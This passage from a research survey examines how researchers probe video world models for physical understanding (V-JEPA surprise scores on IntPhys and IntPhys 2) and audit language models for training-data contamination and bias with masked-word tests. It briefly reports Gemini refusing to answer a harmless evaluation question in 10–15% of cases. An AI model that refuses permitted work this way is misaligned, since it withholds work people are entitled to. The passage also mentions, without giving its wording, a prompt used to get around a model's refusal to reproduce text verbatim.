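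Recovering objects and depth from a masked video predictor does not show that the network contains a map of objects or a table of distances that it uses. The researcher produces the object map by choosing which patch to move, holding others still, measuring the flow and setting a threshold. A network that moved each pixel along with neighbours of a similar colour would give good segments for a plain white cup without representing objects. Testing patterned cups against similar backgrounds would help to rule this out.

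Venkatesh and colleagues' contact tests show a related limit. The researchers trained a linear classifier on CWM's activations to predict whether two objects would touch, then added the extracted flow, the segments and the activations at the most informative patches to its inputs. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.9%. It stayed at 89.1% on the easier task of detecting a contact that had already happened. The added inputs made some information easier for a classifier to use, but the experiment does not test whether the predictor uses that information when it fills in a frame.

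Evidence about what a model uses internally has to come from inside the network. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a masked video predictor on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. When the model predicted the motion of an object that a hand was moving, several attention heads consistently followed the hand, as expected if the model used the hand's motion to predict the object's. Attention alone is weak evidence, though. A stronger test would be to block those heads and see whether the object stops moving in the prediction.

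The same model's results show how much the read-outs have improved since 2023. Its flow was competitive with supervised networks on DAVIS. It judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy, using the flow between the left and right images of a stereo pair instead of an imagined camera movement. Its segments rivalled those of some supervised networks on a benchmark that defines objects much as Bear and colleagues do. V-JEPA 2 and other models did worse, but Aw and colleagues warn that this may only mean that the read-outs cannot extract what those models have learned.

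### Models that also answer questions

The read-outs cannot be applied directly to an ordinary video-language model, because it does not predict frames where a mark could reappear. A researcher could mark a point and ask the model where it went, but the result would depend on how the question was worded.

Ψ-0.6 is the closest this line of work has come to language models. It has 8 billion parameters and generates text as well as images, flow, depth and camera positions. It builds on a method from *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025). According to *FlowBench* (2026), that method extracts flow, depth and segments from a video predictor without task-specific training, then adds them to the model as new types of token. After this, a model's ability to produce flow is no longer evidence of what it learned from predicting video alone, because its training included flow.

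The design does make it easier to test whether a model uses the information it can extract. In *Ψ-0.6*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) gave the model several views of a scene and asked questions such as what would be visible after a left turn. When it answered directly, it got at most 51.3% right. When it first estimated how the camera had moved between the views, picked the view that matched the turn and answered from that, it got 57.7% right. Its direct answers therefore did not make full use of the camera movement it could estimate. Part of the gain may come from having only one view to consider, which a control with a randomly chosen view would test.

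Ψ-0.6 can also answer questions about hypothetical movements, such as whether sliding a box to the left would make it hide a cup. It predicts the flow, then the resulting picture, then the answer. On simulated scenes its accuracy came close to that of leading open video-language and image-language models, so predicting the movement has not yet given it a clear advantage. A researcher could test whether the answer depends on the predicted flow by substituting a flow in which the box slides to the right and seeing whether the answer changes.

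## Prediction error as a measure of physical understanding

A researcher can also have a video model predict what comes next and measure how far the prediction is from what appears. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. A model that has learned that hidden objects continue to exist should make a larger error than when the ball reappears. This test needs no marks or shifted patches, and it works for models such as V-JEPA that predict features instead of pixels.

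### The violation-of-expectation test

Developmental psychologists designed the violation-of-expectation test for infants, who cannot answer questions. They show an infant two similar scenes, one physically impossible, and measure how long the infant looks at each. A longer look at the impossible scene suggests that the infant expected something else.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA without training it further. The two videos in a pair are the same except for the event that breaks a physical rule. For each video, the procedure is:

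1. Give the encoder $C$ frames as context, starting at frame $t$.
2. Have the predictor estimate the features of the next $M$ frames.
3. Encode the real video and keep the features of those $M$ frames.
4. Record the distance between the two sets of features.
5. Move forward two frames and repeat.

The distance is the surprise at time $t$,

$$S_t = \lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(V_{t:t+C})) - \bar{E}_\theta(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1$$

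where the second term includes only the features of the future frames. The video with the higher average surprise counts as the impossible one, so guessing gives 50%. In this invented example, the ball should come out from behind the screen at the third step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball reappears | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ball never reappears | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

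The rule correctly picks the second video, but it ignores the size of the difference, which is usually small. On 60 real pairs about hidden objects, Garrido and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.008. The average surprise for the possible videos was 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Ordinary differences between scenes were therefore larger than the effect of the violation, so the rule only works on pairs. To classify a single video, Garrido and colleagues used its maximum surprise instead, which depends less on how difficult the rest of the scene is to predict.

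### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues used two sets of simulated videos, IntPhys and GRASP, and one set of real ones, InfLevel-lab. The largest V-JEPA model identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel-lab pairs. To break the results down by property, they trained a smaller version five times and compared those five models to 20 networks with random weights. The table lists the properties on which training made a statistically significant difference.

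| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Hidden objects continue to exist | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Objects move along continuous paths | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Hidden objects continue to exist | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Objects move along continuous paths | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Objects need support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
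| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Objects do not change direction by themselves | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | Hidden objects continue to exist | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training made no significant difference to V-JEPA's results on colour, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab. The two InfLevel-lab tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, but V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at a time. This limit does not explain the results for collisions and solidity in GRASP. For those, Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate may have been too low, or that such interactions may be rare in the training videos.

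Each model's score on each property comes from the context length that worked best, so the figures show the most a model could achieve. Using a single context length throughout lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

On the larger private test set of IntPhys, V-JEPA's error rate on pairs was below 0.3%, compared with 12.5% to 30% for people recruited online. The gap was much smaller for single videos, where V-JEPA's error was 19% to 30% and people's was 24% to 38%. Both V-JEPA and people did worse when the violation took place behind a screen.

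### Other models and the choice of training videos

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than networks with random weights. The comparison with the language models is inexact because they have no surprise score. Garrido and colleagues instead asked them in words which of two videos was impossible. Gemini refused to choose in 10% to 15% of its answers, and these refusals were counted as errors.

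Garrido and colleagues conclude that physical understanding depends on predicting in a learned feature space. A later result shows that the space used for scoring matters too. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, tested Cosmos, which predicts compressed codes and then turns them into pixels. Its accuracy on IntPhys was at chance when they measured error in pixels and about 85% when they measured it in codes. Scoring by pixel error can therefore miss information that the model's predictions contain.

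The choice of training videos had a large effect. V-JEPA scored close to chance after training only on short clips of hand movements, better after training on human activities, and best after training on HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos. With 128 hours of HowTo100M, it scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, although the videos were repeated until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The masking pattern mattered less. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification.

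Garrido and colleagues take these results as evidence against the view that a system needs built-in knowledge of objects to learn intuitive physics. This conclusion depends on whether a higher error on the impossible video reflects knowledge of physics.

### IntPhys 2 and the ball that did not reappear

IntPhys has plain scenes and a fixed camera. Bordes and colleagues built a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, with 1,416 realistic simulated videos, many with a moving camera. As in IntPhys, each scene has four videos, in which the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight down a path if the path is clear, but not if a brick block stands in the way.

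The table gives accuracy on the main set of IntPhys 2 and on the original benchmark.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Humans | not reported | 96.4% |

These are each model's best results from several settings. The human score is a majority vote of three people who judged one video at a time, which is harder than comparing two.

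Memory explains part of the drop. Objects stay hidden longer in IntPhys 2, and Bordes and colleagues note that V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 did best with a window of less than three seconds, which is too short to judge most of the scenes. They also examined in detail one simple scene with a ball, using a context long enough to include the ball before it disappeared. V-JEPA's surprise rose when the ball rolled into view and sped up, but when the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. To detect the violation, the model would have had to use information from almost 200 frames earlier. Although this is only one scene, it shows that surprise can rise with visible motion without rising at a physical violation.

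### Training on what children see

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether more natural training videos would help. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52%, a VideoMAE model trained on SAYCam scored 53%, and the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of HowTo100M scored 54%.

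Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and suggest adding data about a child's own movements. The results are weak evidence for this because every model scores near chance, so the benchmark cannot show whether one kind of training data is better than another. The model that scored 54% on this benchmark scored above 70% on every property of the original IntPhys.

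The SAYCam model also had much less training than V-JEPA 2. According to *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026), its saved training state records about 467,000 clips, or roughly 260 hours of video, which is less than one full pass through SAYCam. The figure for V-JEPA 2 is about 405 million clips.

### When the error follows the motion

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, argue that prediction error measures how hard a video is to predict, and that physics is only one possible source of that difficulty. Their main experiment separates motion from physical possibility. A simulated ball falls towards either a solid platform or one with a gap, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only if the platform is solid, and falling further only if it has a gap.

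They made 256 versions with different ball sizes, colours and camera positions, and tested the largest V-JEPA 2 model. The model received the first 12 frames, in which the ball was still falling, and predicted the remaining 36. If its prediction error measured physical surprise, the error would be higher for the impossible event in both settings.

| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Possible event | Ball stops | Ball falls through |
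| Impossible event | Ball falls through | Ball stops in mid-air |
| Impossible minus possible error | −0.0067 | +0.0069 |
| The same, with hue shifted throughout | −0.0078 | +0.0075 |

Stopping produced the higher error in both settings. The differences in error between the impossible and possible events nearly cancel across the two settings, as they would if the error depended only on the motion. Their average, which estimates the effect of impossibility, is about 0.0001 with the original colours and −0.0002 with the shifted ones. The estimate is rough because the shadows and the visibility of the ball also differ between the settings. Testing only the gap would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 has higher error when physics is violated, and testing only the solid platform would have suggested the opposite.

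Hristov and colleagues also tested whether one error threshold could identify impossible events without a matched video. They chose the threshold on 24 separate versions of the scene and applied it unchanged to the 256 test versions. The threshold was correct 80.7% of the time with the gap but only 27.1% with the solid platform, where it flagged every possible event as impossible. Across both settings, it was correct 53.9% of the time and flagged 69% of the possible events as impossible.

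### Still frames, colours and actions

A model's prediction error can be high even when nothing happens in a video, although such a video should be easy to predict. Hristov and colleagues took 192 videos of objects colliding, toppling or being pushed into water and cut them into 16-frame segments. They then replaced every frame in a segment with a copy of its first, middle or last frame. A smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error on the frozen versions than on the originals in about 84% of segments.

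Part of this may be another form of missingness bias, since a perfectly still clip is unusual input for a model trained on natural video. The scoring program also processed all 16 frames before selecting the context, so information about the target frames could reach the predictor. Hristov and colleagues kept this step because the released software includes it, but it makes the result less informative about whether the model can predict future frames from earlier ones alone.

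Recolouring or darkening a whole segment lowered the error, although neither changes what the objects do. When the change affected only the last four frames, the average effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A sudden colour change is also a poor control, because objects do not normally change colour, so a model with good physical expectations should respond to it.

Three other models predict the next frame from the current ones and an action, such as a push on a block. Feeding them the reverse of the true action raised the error in all three, so they do use the action. In the block-pushing task, however, changing a colour raised the error more than reversing the action did, by an average of 0.050 versus 0.003 for DINO-WM, one of the three models. Hristov and colleagues had matched the two changes for their effect on the pixels, but this does not make them equally predictable.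 A large response to colour also does not show whether the model predicts the right motion.

### Measuring error where the violation is visible

Xu and Cai address a different weakness of the usual score, which averages the error over the whole picture even though a violation may occupy only a small part of it for a short time. They measure the error only where and when the two videos in a pair show the object differently.

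The first frame in which the object's outline differs between the two videos marks the start of the violation. From then on, the violation region consists of the pixels that belong to the object in one video but not in the other. V-JEPA's error is available for each token, so Xu and Cai select every token $k$ that overlaps the region. With $e_k$ for the error at a token and $A$ for the selected tokens, the score for a pair is

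$$S_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A}\left(e_k^{\text{impossible}} - e_k^{\text{possible}}\right)$$

A positive score counts as correct. If $A$ contains all the predicted tokens, this is the usual global score.

A small background effect can reverse the global result. Suppose the violation covers 2% of the tokens and the impossible video's error is 0.05 higher there, which adds only 0.001 to the global score. If its error is 0.002 lower on average across the other tokens, the global score is negative and the answer is wrong.

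Xu and Cai found real cases of both kinds in Physical Concepts, a set of short clips. In one pair, the score was +0.069 in the violation region and −0.017 overall. In another, it was −0.032 in the region and +0.0007 overall, so the usual method gave the right answer even though the score in the violation region had the wrong sign.

They counted such cases for a V-JEPA model early in its training on BabyView, a collection of video from cameras worn by young children.

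| | Correct in the violation region | Wrong in the violation region |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong overall | 24 | 60 |

The global and local scores disagree on 43 of 150 pairs, or 28.7%. The global score got 66 pairs right, but in 19 of these the local score, measured at the violation itself, did not support the right answer. However, the model was right on only 44% of pairs by the global score and 47% by the local one, both below chance. A model that has learned little often produces score differences close to zero, whose signs can easily disagree, so we can't tell from these figures how often a good model is right for the wrong reason.

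Agreement between the two methods is not evidence of knowledge either. It was about 89% before training, fell to about 59%, and returned to about 89% by the end, while accuracy on Physical Concepts stayed near 50%.

Results for better models are mixed. On continuous motion in Physical Concepts, the SAYCam model's accuracy fell from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted prediction error only in the violation region, which suggests that much of its success came from elsewhere in the picture. The original V-JEPA, trained on about two million videos, improved from about 68% to 73%. Like V-JEPA 2, it also kept a fairly high score on whether objects stay unchanged. All four models tested scored below 50% on whether objects keep moving in the same direction, whichever method Xu and Cai used.

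The local score is also biased. When a ball vanishes, the violation region shows a moving ball in the possible video and plain background in the impossible one. Background is easier to predict, so the possible video may have the higher error even if the model correctly predicted that the ball would still be there. In one such case in IntPhys, three of the four models had a higher error on the possible video, and Xu and Cai suggest that motion is the reason. An object that appears from nowhere would create the opposite bias. Measuring error only in the violation region therefore does not remove the need for a design in which the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another.

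Error outside the region can also be relevant. V-JEPA's encoder combines information from across the clip, so a missing ball can change the features of surrounding tokens. The local score tests for evidence at the violation, but a negative result does not prove that the global score was right by accident.

### Physical information inside the models

A model may contain physical information that its prediction error does not reveal. Hristov and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* and *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?*, to support the view that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE 2 contain physics-related structure that researchers can find by testing the activations layer by layer.

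Their own trained probes give a more modest result. They fitted linear classifiers to activations on IntPhys 2 and tested them on unseen scenes. The classifiers had to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, or identify which of four colour and brightness settings a video had.

| Source of information | Possible or impossible (chance 50%) | Colour version (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.9% | 97.7% |
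| VideoMAE 2 | 49.2% | 95.3% |
| Simple pixel statistics | 50.0% | 79.1% |

V-JEPA 2 therefore contains some information about whether an event is possible. When Hristov and colleagues used only videos with the original colours, it scored 54.8% and no longer had a clear advantage over pixel statistics. VideoMAE 2's low score is consistent with the studies that found physical structure in it. A model can represent, for example, an object's movement even if a linear classifier cannot determine from its representations whether the whole event obeys the laws of physics.

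Colour changes also have less influence in V-JEPA 2's later layers. A change of hue moved the activation by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos at the first layer and by 8% at the last. The directions associated with appearance accounted for 40% of the difference between possible and impossible events at the first layer and 6% at the last. The model seems to separate physics from appearance gradually across its layers. But distances between activations barely helped Hristov and colleagues predict how the error would change in the falling-ball experiment. Adding these distances to simple facts about the scene and visible motion raised the explained variance only from 0.771 to 0.774.

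The internal evidence and the error-based evidence both indicate that V-JEPA 2 has learned something relevant to physics. But the internal evidence does not validate the error-based evidence, because the error can still vary with the motion, as it did in the falling-ball experiment.

### Conditions for a claim about physics

Neither critique repeats all the earlier tests with its new controls, so it is unclear how many of the earlier conclusions still hold. V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys is still a strong result. The benchmark shows the same motion in possible and impossible settings, so a model whose error depended only on the motion would get about half the pairs right, as V-JEPA 2 would in the falling-ball experiment. V-JEPA's error must also have depended on how the motion fits the setting, at least in simple scenes with short gaps.

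The broader conclusion that V-JEPA understands intuitive physics has less support. Accuracy near 55% on IntPhys 2 limits that conclusion to simple scenes, and the falling-ball experiment adds to Garrido and colleagues' earlier evidence that the model is weak on solidity. GRASP's results need particular care because its designers intended it for judging single videos, and Garrido and colleagues found that networks with random weights could sometimes do well by using irrelevant differences between the two videos in a pair.

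A claim that prediction error reflects physical knowledge needs at least the following evidence:

- The impossible event has the higher error in every setting tested, including settings where the same motion is possible.
- The difference remains when the researcher changes the colours of both videos throughout.
- The difference is present at the time and place of the violation, with vanishing and appearing objects equally common.
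- The context includes the frames needed to judge the event, and the model can use information from that far back.
- A network with random weights does not achieve the same result.

Judging single videos also requires a fixed threshold that works on new scenes. Researchers already use scores of this kind to choose physically plausible clips from the output of video generators, where no matched impossible video is available. With a score like the one in the falling-ball experiment, such a filter would favour clips in which the ball falls, whether or not a platform is in the way.

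## Auditing training data and social bias with fill-in-the-blank tests

To audit a model's training data, a researcher hides something that the context cannot supply, such as a character's name, and treats a correct answer as evidence that the model saw the text in training. To test grammar, the researcher would instead hide a word that the rest of the sentence determines. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders use these audits to look for copyrighted books and benchmark questions. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) warn in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that contamination, the overlap between test data and training data, can inflate a model's scores.

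The strength of the evidence depends on how often the model would fill the same gap in a text it had never seen. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the model saw the text by

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{seen})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{unseen})}$$

Suppose a model restores 40% of the masked names in texts from its training data and 1% of those in unseen texts. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that a text was in the training data by 40. A wrong answer multiplies them by $0.60/0.99 \approx 0.61$, which is weak evidence that the text was absent. If the model instead restores 35% of the names in unseen texts, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.14. Every audit must therefore measure the success rate on unseen texts as a baseline.

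### Guessing a character's name

Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, audited 571 works of English-language fiction with a test they call the name cloze:

1. Find passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one person's name and no other names.
2. Draw 100 such passages at random from each book and replace the name with a mask.
3. Tell the model that it has seen the passage in training, and require a one-word guess.
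4. Count the share of exact matches for each book.

As a baseline, always guessing "Mary", the most frequent name, would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers also tried the task using only the passages and got none right.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% | 0% |
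| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% | 0% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% | 0% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% | 13% |

BERT's result for *Fifty Shades of Grey* is the best evidence that the test works, because Chang and colleagues could check it against the training data. BERT trained on BookCorpus, which its creators had described as a collection of free books by unpublished authors. Chang and colleagues searched a copy and found the novel in it. But BERT still missed 87% of the names, so failing the test is only weak evidence that a model didn't train on a book.

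GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on novels published before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 2.0% on fiction in English from outside the United States and Britain, and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. These low scores may mean that the books were missing from the training data, or appeared too rarely for GPT-4 to memorise them. Scores tended to be higher for books quoted on more web pages. The rank correlation between a book's score and its number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones.

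A high score doesn't prove that the whole novel was in the training data. Many of the quotations came from reviews and study guides, and a model might recognise a scene from a summary and supply the hero's name. Chang and colleagues accept that the test cannot rule this out, but argue that familiarity is enough to spoil an evaluation. When they asked GPT-4 to date a novel from a passage, its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books with the highest name-cloze scores and 14.5 years for the 10% with the lowest.

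The 0.6% baseline is also an average over all the books, so it can be far too low for a particular book. A model that always guessed "Mary" would score well on *The Secret Garden*, whose heroine is Mary. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4's wrong guesses were about four times as likely to be names typical of its best-memorised books as names typical of its least-memorised ones. An auditor could correct for this tendency by counting how often the model guesses the same name for passages from other books.

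### Names in papers published after training

*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Chamezopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the baseline on scientific papers instead of assuming it. The study used about 100 excerpts from papers published in late 2020, which the models had probably seen, and about 100 from papers published between November 2024 and April 2025, after all six models were trained. The last column below divides the rate of correct answers on the older excerpts by the rate on the newer ones. This gives the factor by which a correct answer changes the odds that a model has seen an excerpt.

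| Model | Correct, 2020 papers | Correct, later papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 60.4% | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 50.0% | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 38.5% | 1.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.8% | 30.2% | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8% | 38.5% | 0.98 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 34.4% | 1.07 |

The models restored 30% to 60% of the names in papers that cannot have been in their training data, so a correct answer provides almost no evidence that a model was trained on a paper. The ratios could be somewhat too low because some of the 2020 papers may not have been in the training data. This does not affect the false-positive rates in the middle column.

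Janicki and colleagues conclude that tests based only on a model's output may not be a viable way to identify training data. Their evidence on the name cloze supports a narrower conclusion. Their excerpts were about 500 characters long and could contain several names, whereas Chang and colleagues used only excerpts with no name other than the hidden one. A scientific passage that mentions one method or instrument often makes the name of another easy to guess. When Janicki and colleagues hid every name in each excerpt, all six models did better on the older papers than on the later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 45.8% of the names in the older papers and 36.2% in the later ones. That gap is consistent with some memorisation, but the 36.2% baseline is still very high.

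They also report false-positive rates of up to 80% on Wikipedia, but these are harder to interpret. They counted the 2020 versions of articles as seen and the 2025 versions of the same articles as unseen, so any "unseen" paragraph that nobody had edited since 2020 would have been in the training data.

### Guessing a wrong answer

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed Testset Slot Guessing, or TS-Guessing, for multiple-choice benchmarks. The researcher replaces one wrong option with a mask, shows the model the question and the other options, and asks for the missing text. The test masks a wrong option because a model can often work out the right answer but should have no way to work out the exact wording of a wrong one.

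On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, ChatGPT restored 52% of the missing options exactly and GPT-4 restored 57%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had compared 1,000 MMLU questions with GPT-4's training data and estimated that about 0.6% were contaminated. The two figures measure different things, since a search for overlapping text can miss reworded copies. But a gap would also be expected if the models could guess many of the wrong options.

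Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied the method to 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of 57 subjects. They ran two tests on each question. In the first, they hid a wrong option and told the model which answer was correct. In the second, they hid the longest content word in the question. They flagged a question as contaminated if the model's guess shared at least half its tokens with the hidden option, or if the model restored the hidden word exactly.

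| Model | Flagged by either test | Word, exact | Option, at least half | Option, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 0% | 76.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.1% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 15.0% |

On average, the tests flagged 72.5% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the models have memorised the vast majority of them. This conclusion depends on baselines that assume random guessing, which are about 0% for an exact option, 5% for half of an option and 0.002% for a word. The paper does not run the tests on questions the models could not have seen.

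The baseline for words is certainly too low, because it is the chance of drawing the right word from a vocabulary of 50,000 without using the context. Wettig and colleagues' 2022 masked models had a perplexity of 17.7, which means they typically gave the hidden token a probability of about 1 in 18, or 5.6%, nearly 3,000 times the baseline. Long content words are harder to predict than average, but today's models are also much better.

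Many wrong options are guessable too. Every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject describes two situations and offers the same four options, the possible combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong", so anyone can work out a hidden option from the other three. The threshold of half the tokens makes passing easier still. If each word counts as a token, a model that guesses "20 m/s" when the hidden option is "15 m/s" passes despite getting the number wrong.

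Reddy M and Karmakar support their conclusion with a web search, which flagged 13.8% of the questions because the results contained much of their text and the correct answer. Both methods found the most contamination in science and mathematics, followed by professional subjects, social sciences and humanities. However, numbers and units also make scientific options easier to guess, which weakens this agreement as evidence.

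DeepSeek-R1's results probably reflect its answer format more than its memory. It never restored a word or an option exactly, while every other model restored at least half the words. Reddy M and Karmakar explain this as "distributed memorization", in which a model stores the meaning of a question without its wording. But R1 also answered only 29.2% of a separate set of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program treated that reasoning as the answer, exact matches would disappear, and a long text could easily contain half the words of an option.

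### Controls for guessable options

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) provided the missing control, a set of new questions, in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They generated 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance from textbooks, then ran TS-Guessing with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on those with short or numerical options. The models guessed far fewer options correctly than on three older benchmarks, but they still guessed some. Islam and colleagues suggest that the models used patterns in the options. A correct guess is therefore not proof of memorisation, even with an exact-match rule.

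The lower rate on new questions is consistent with contamination of the older benchmarks but does not measure how much there is. The new questions are deliberately difficult, and their wrong options may be harder to predict. A bias in the other direction is also possible, since Gemini and Claude helped write the new questions and might be good at guessing options like their own. A cleaner control would have the same people write new questions in the style of the old ones.

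Another solution is to take the baseline from the benchmark itself. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of the questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. Shuffling the file many times shows how much the probability varies by chance, which gives the test a known false-positive rate. The paper found little evidence of pervasive, strong contamination in four public models. But the test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it would not detect contamination if the model was trained on the questions separately or in another order.

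Low guessing rates also need careful interpretation, because they do not rule out contamination. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used TS-Guessing and two other tests to select uncontaminated model-benchmark pairs from 14 models and four benchmarks. But a model may have memorized a question and its answer without the wrong options. It may also refuse to reproduce text. Janicki and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini offered a summary when asked to continue a passage word for word, and had to use a prompt designed to get around this refusal.

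A flag also does not show that memorisation improved a score. Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that they described key terms indirectly. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.8%, but GPT-4o's barely changed (58.8% to 59.4%). TS-Guessing had flagged nearly the same share of questions for both models. Some of Qwen's drop may also have come from the rewriting making questions harder or less clear.

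In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) test benchmarks with pictures by hiding a word in the caption and leaving the picture whole. They repeat the test after translating the caption into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. A model that restores the word only in the original caption has probably seen that caption before. The picture is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Hiding part of the picture instead would require either a model that outputs images or a question about the hidden part that the rest of the picture does not answer.

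### Testing a few informative tokens

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorisation without needing an unguessable gap. A model predicts a token twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with excerpts from similar documents placed before that text. The excerpts should help if the text is new, because they show its style and vocabulary, but they are more likely to interfere if the model has memorised it.

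Each position gets a value $\delta$ of $+1$ if the added context turns a wrong prediction into a right one, $-1$ if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. With $\mu$ for the average of the non-zero values, the contamination score is

$$S = \frac{1-\mu}{2}$$

In a patent text from the training data of Pythia-410M, a small open model, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11. This gives $\mu = -9/13 \approx -0.69$ and a score of 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, context helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, which gives a score of 0.09.

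Only about 10% of positions change, so testing random positions wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues instead choose tokens from the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the document and the added excerpts, even if other words come between them. With 16 positions in each of 100 documents, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries.

They tested the method on 11 open models with known training data. It distinguished whole datasets in the training data from newer, unseen ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Three other methods that use only a model's output scored between 0.56 and 0.73. For single documents, the AUC was only about 0.74, so the method is better suited to auditing a collection than a particular book. Differences in subject or style between the older and newer datasets may have contributed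 to the separation.

The method did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and Lau and colleagues call those audits unreliable. Results for Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly differ between datasets the models had probably seen and datasets from 2026.

MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 datasets on any of these models, including DeepSeek-V3, for which Reddy M and Karmakar had flagged 76.4% of MMLU questions. Lau and colleagues' result doesn't rule out contamination, because their method loses sensitivity when a model already predicts nearly every token correctly. But they measured their baseline, while Reddy M and Karmakar assumed theirs, so their failure to confirm the 76.4% figure is a good reason to distrust it.

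### Measuring social bias with hidden words

Bias audits use a gap that several words could fill, and measure which one the model prefers. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used short templates such as "___ is a programmer". Comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" directly would be misleading, because a model may prefer "he" at the start of any sentence. They therefore hide the occupation as well and use the result as a baseline. For a target word $t$ and an attribute $a$, the association is

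$$\text{assoc}(t, a) = \log \frac{p(t \mid a \text{ visible})}{p(t \mid a \text{ hidden})}$$

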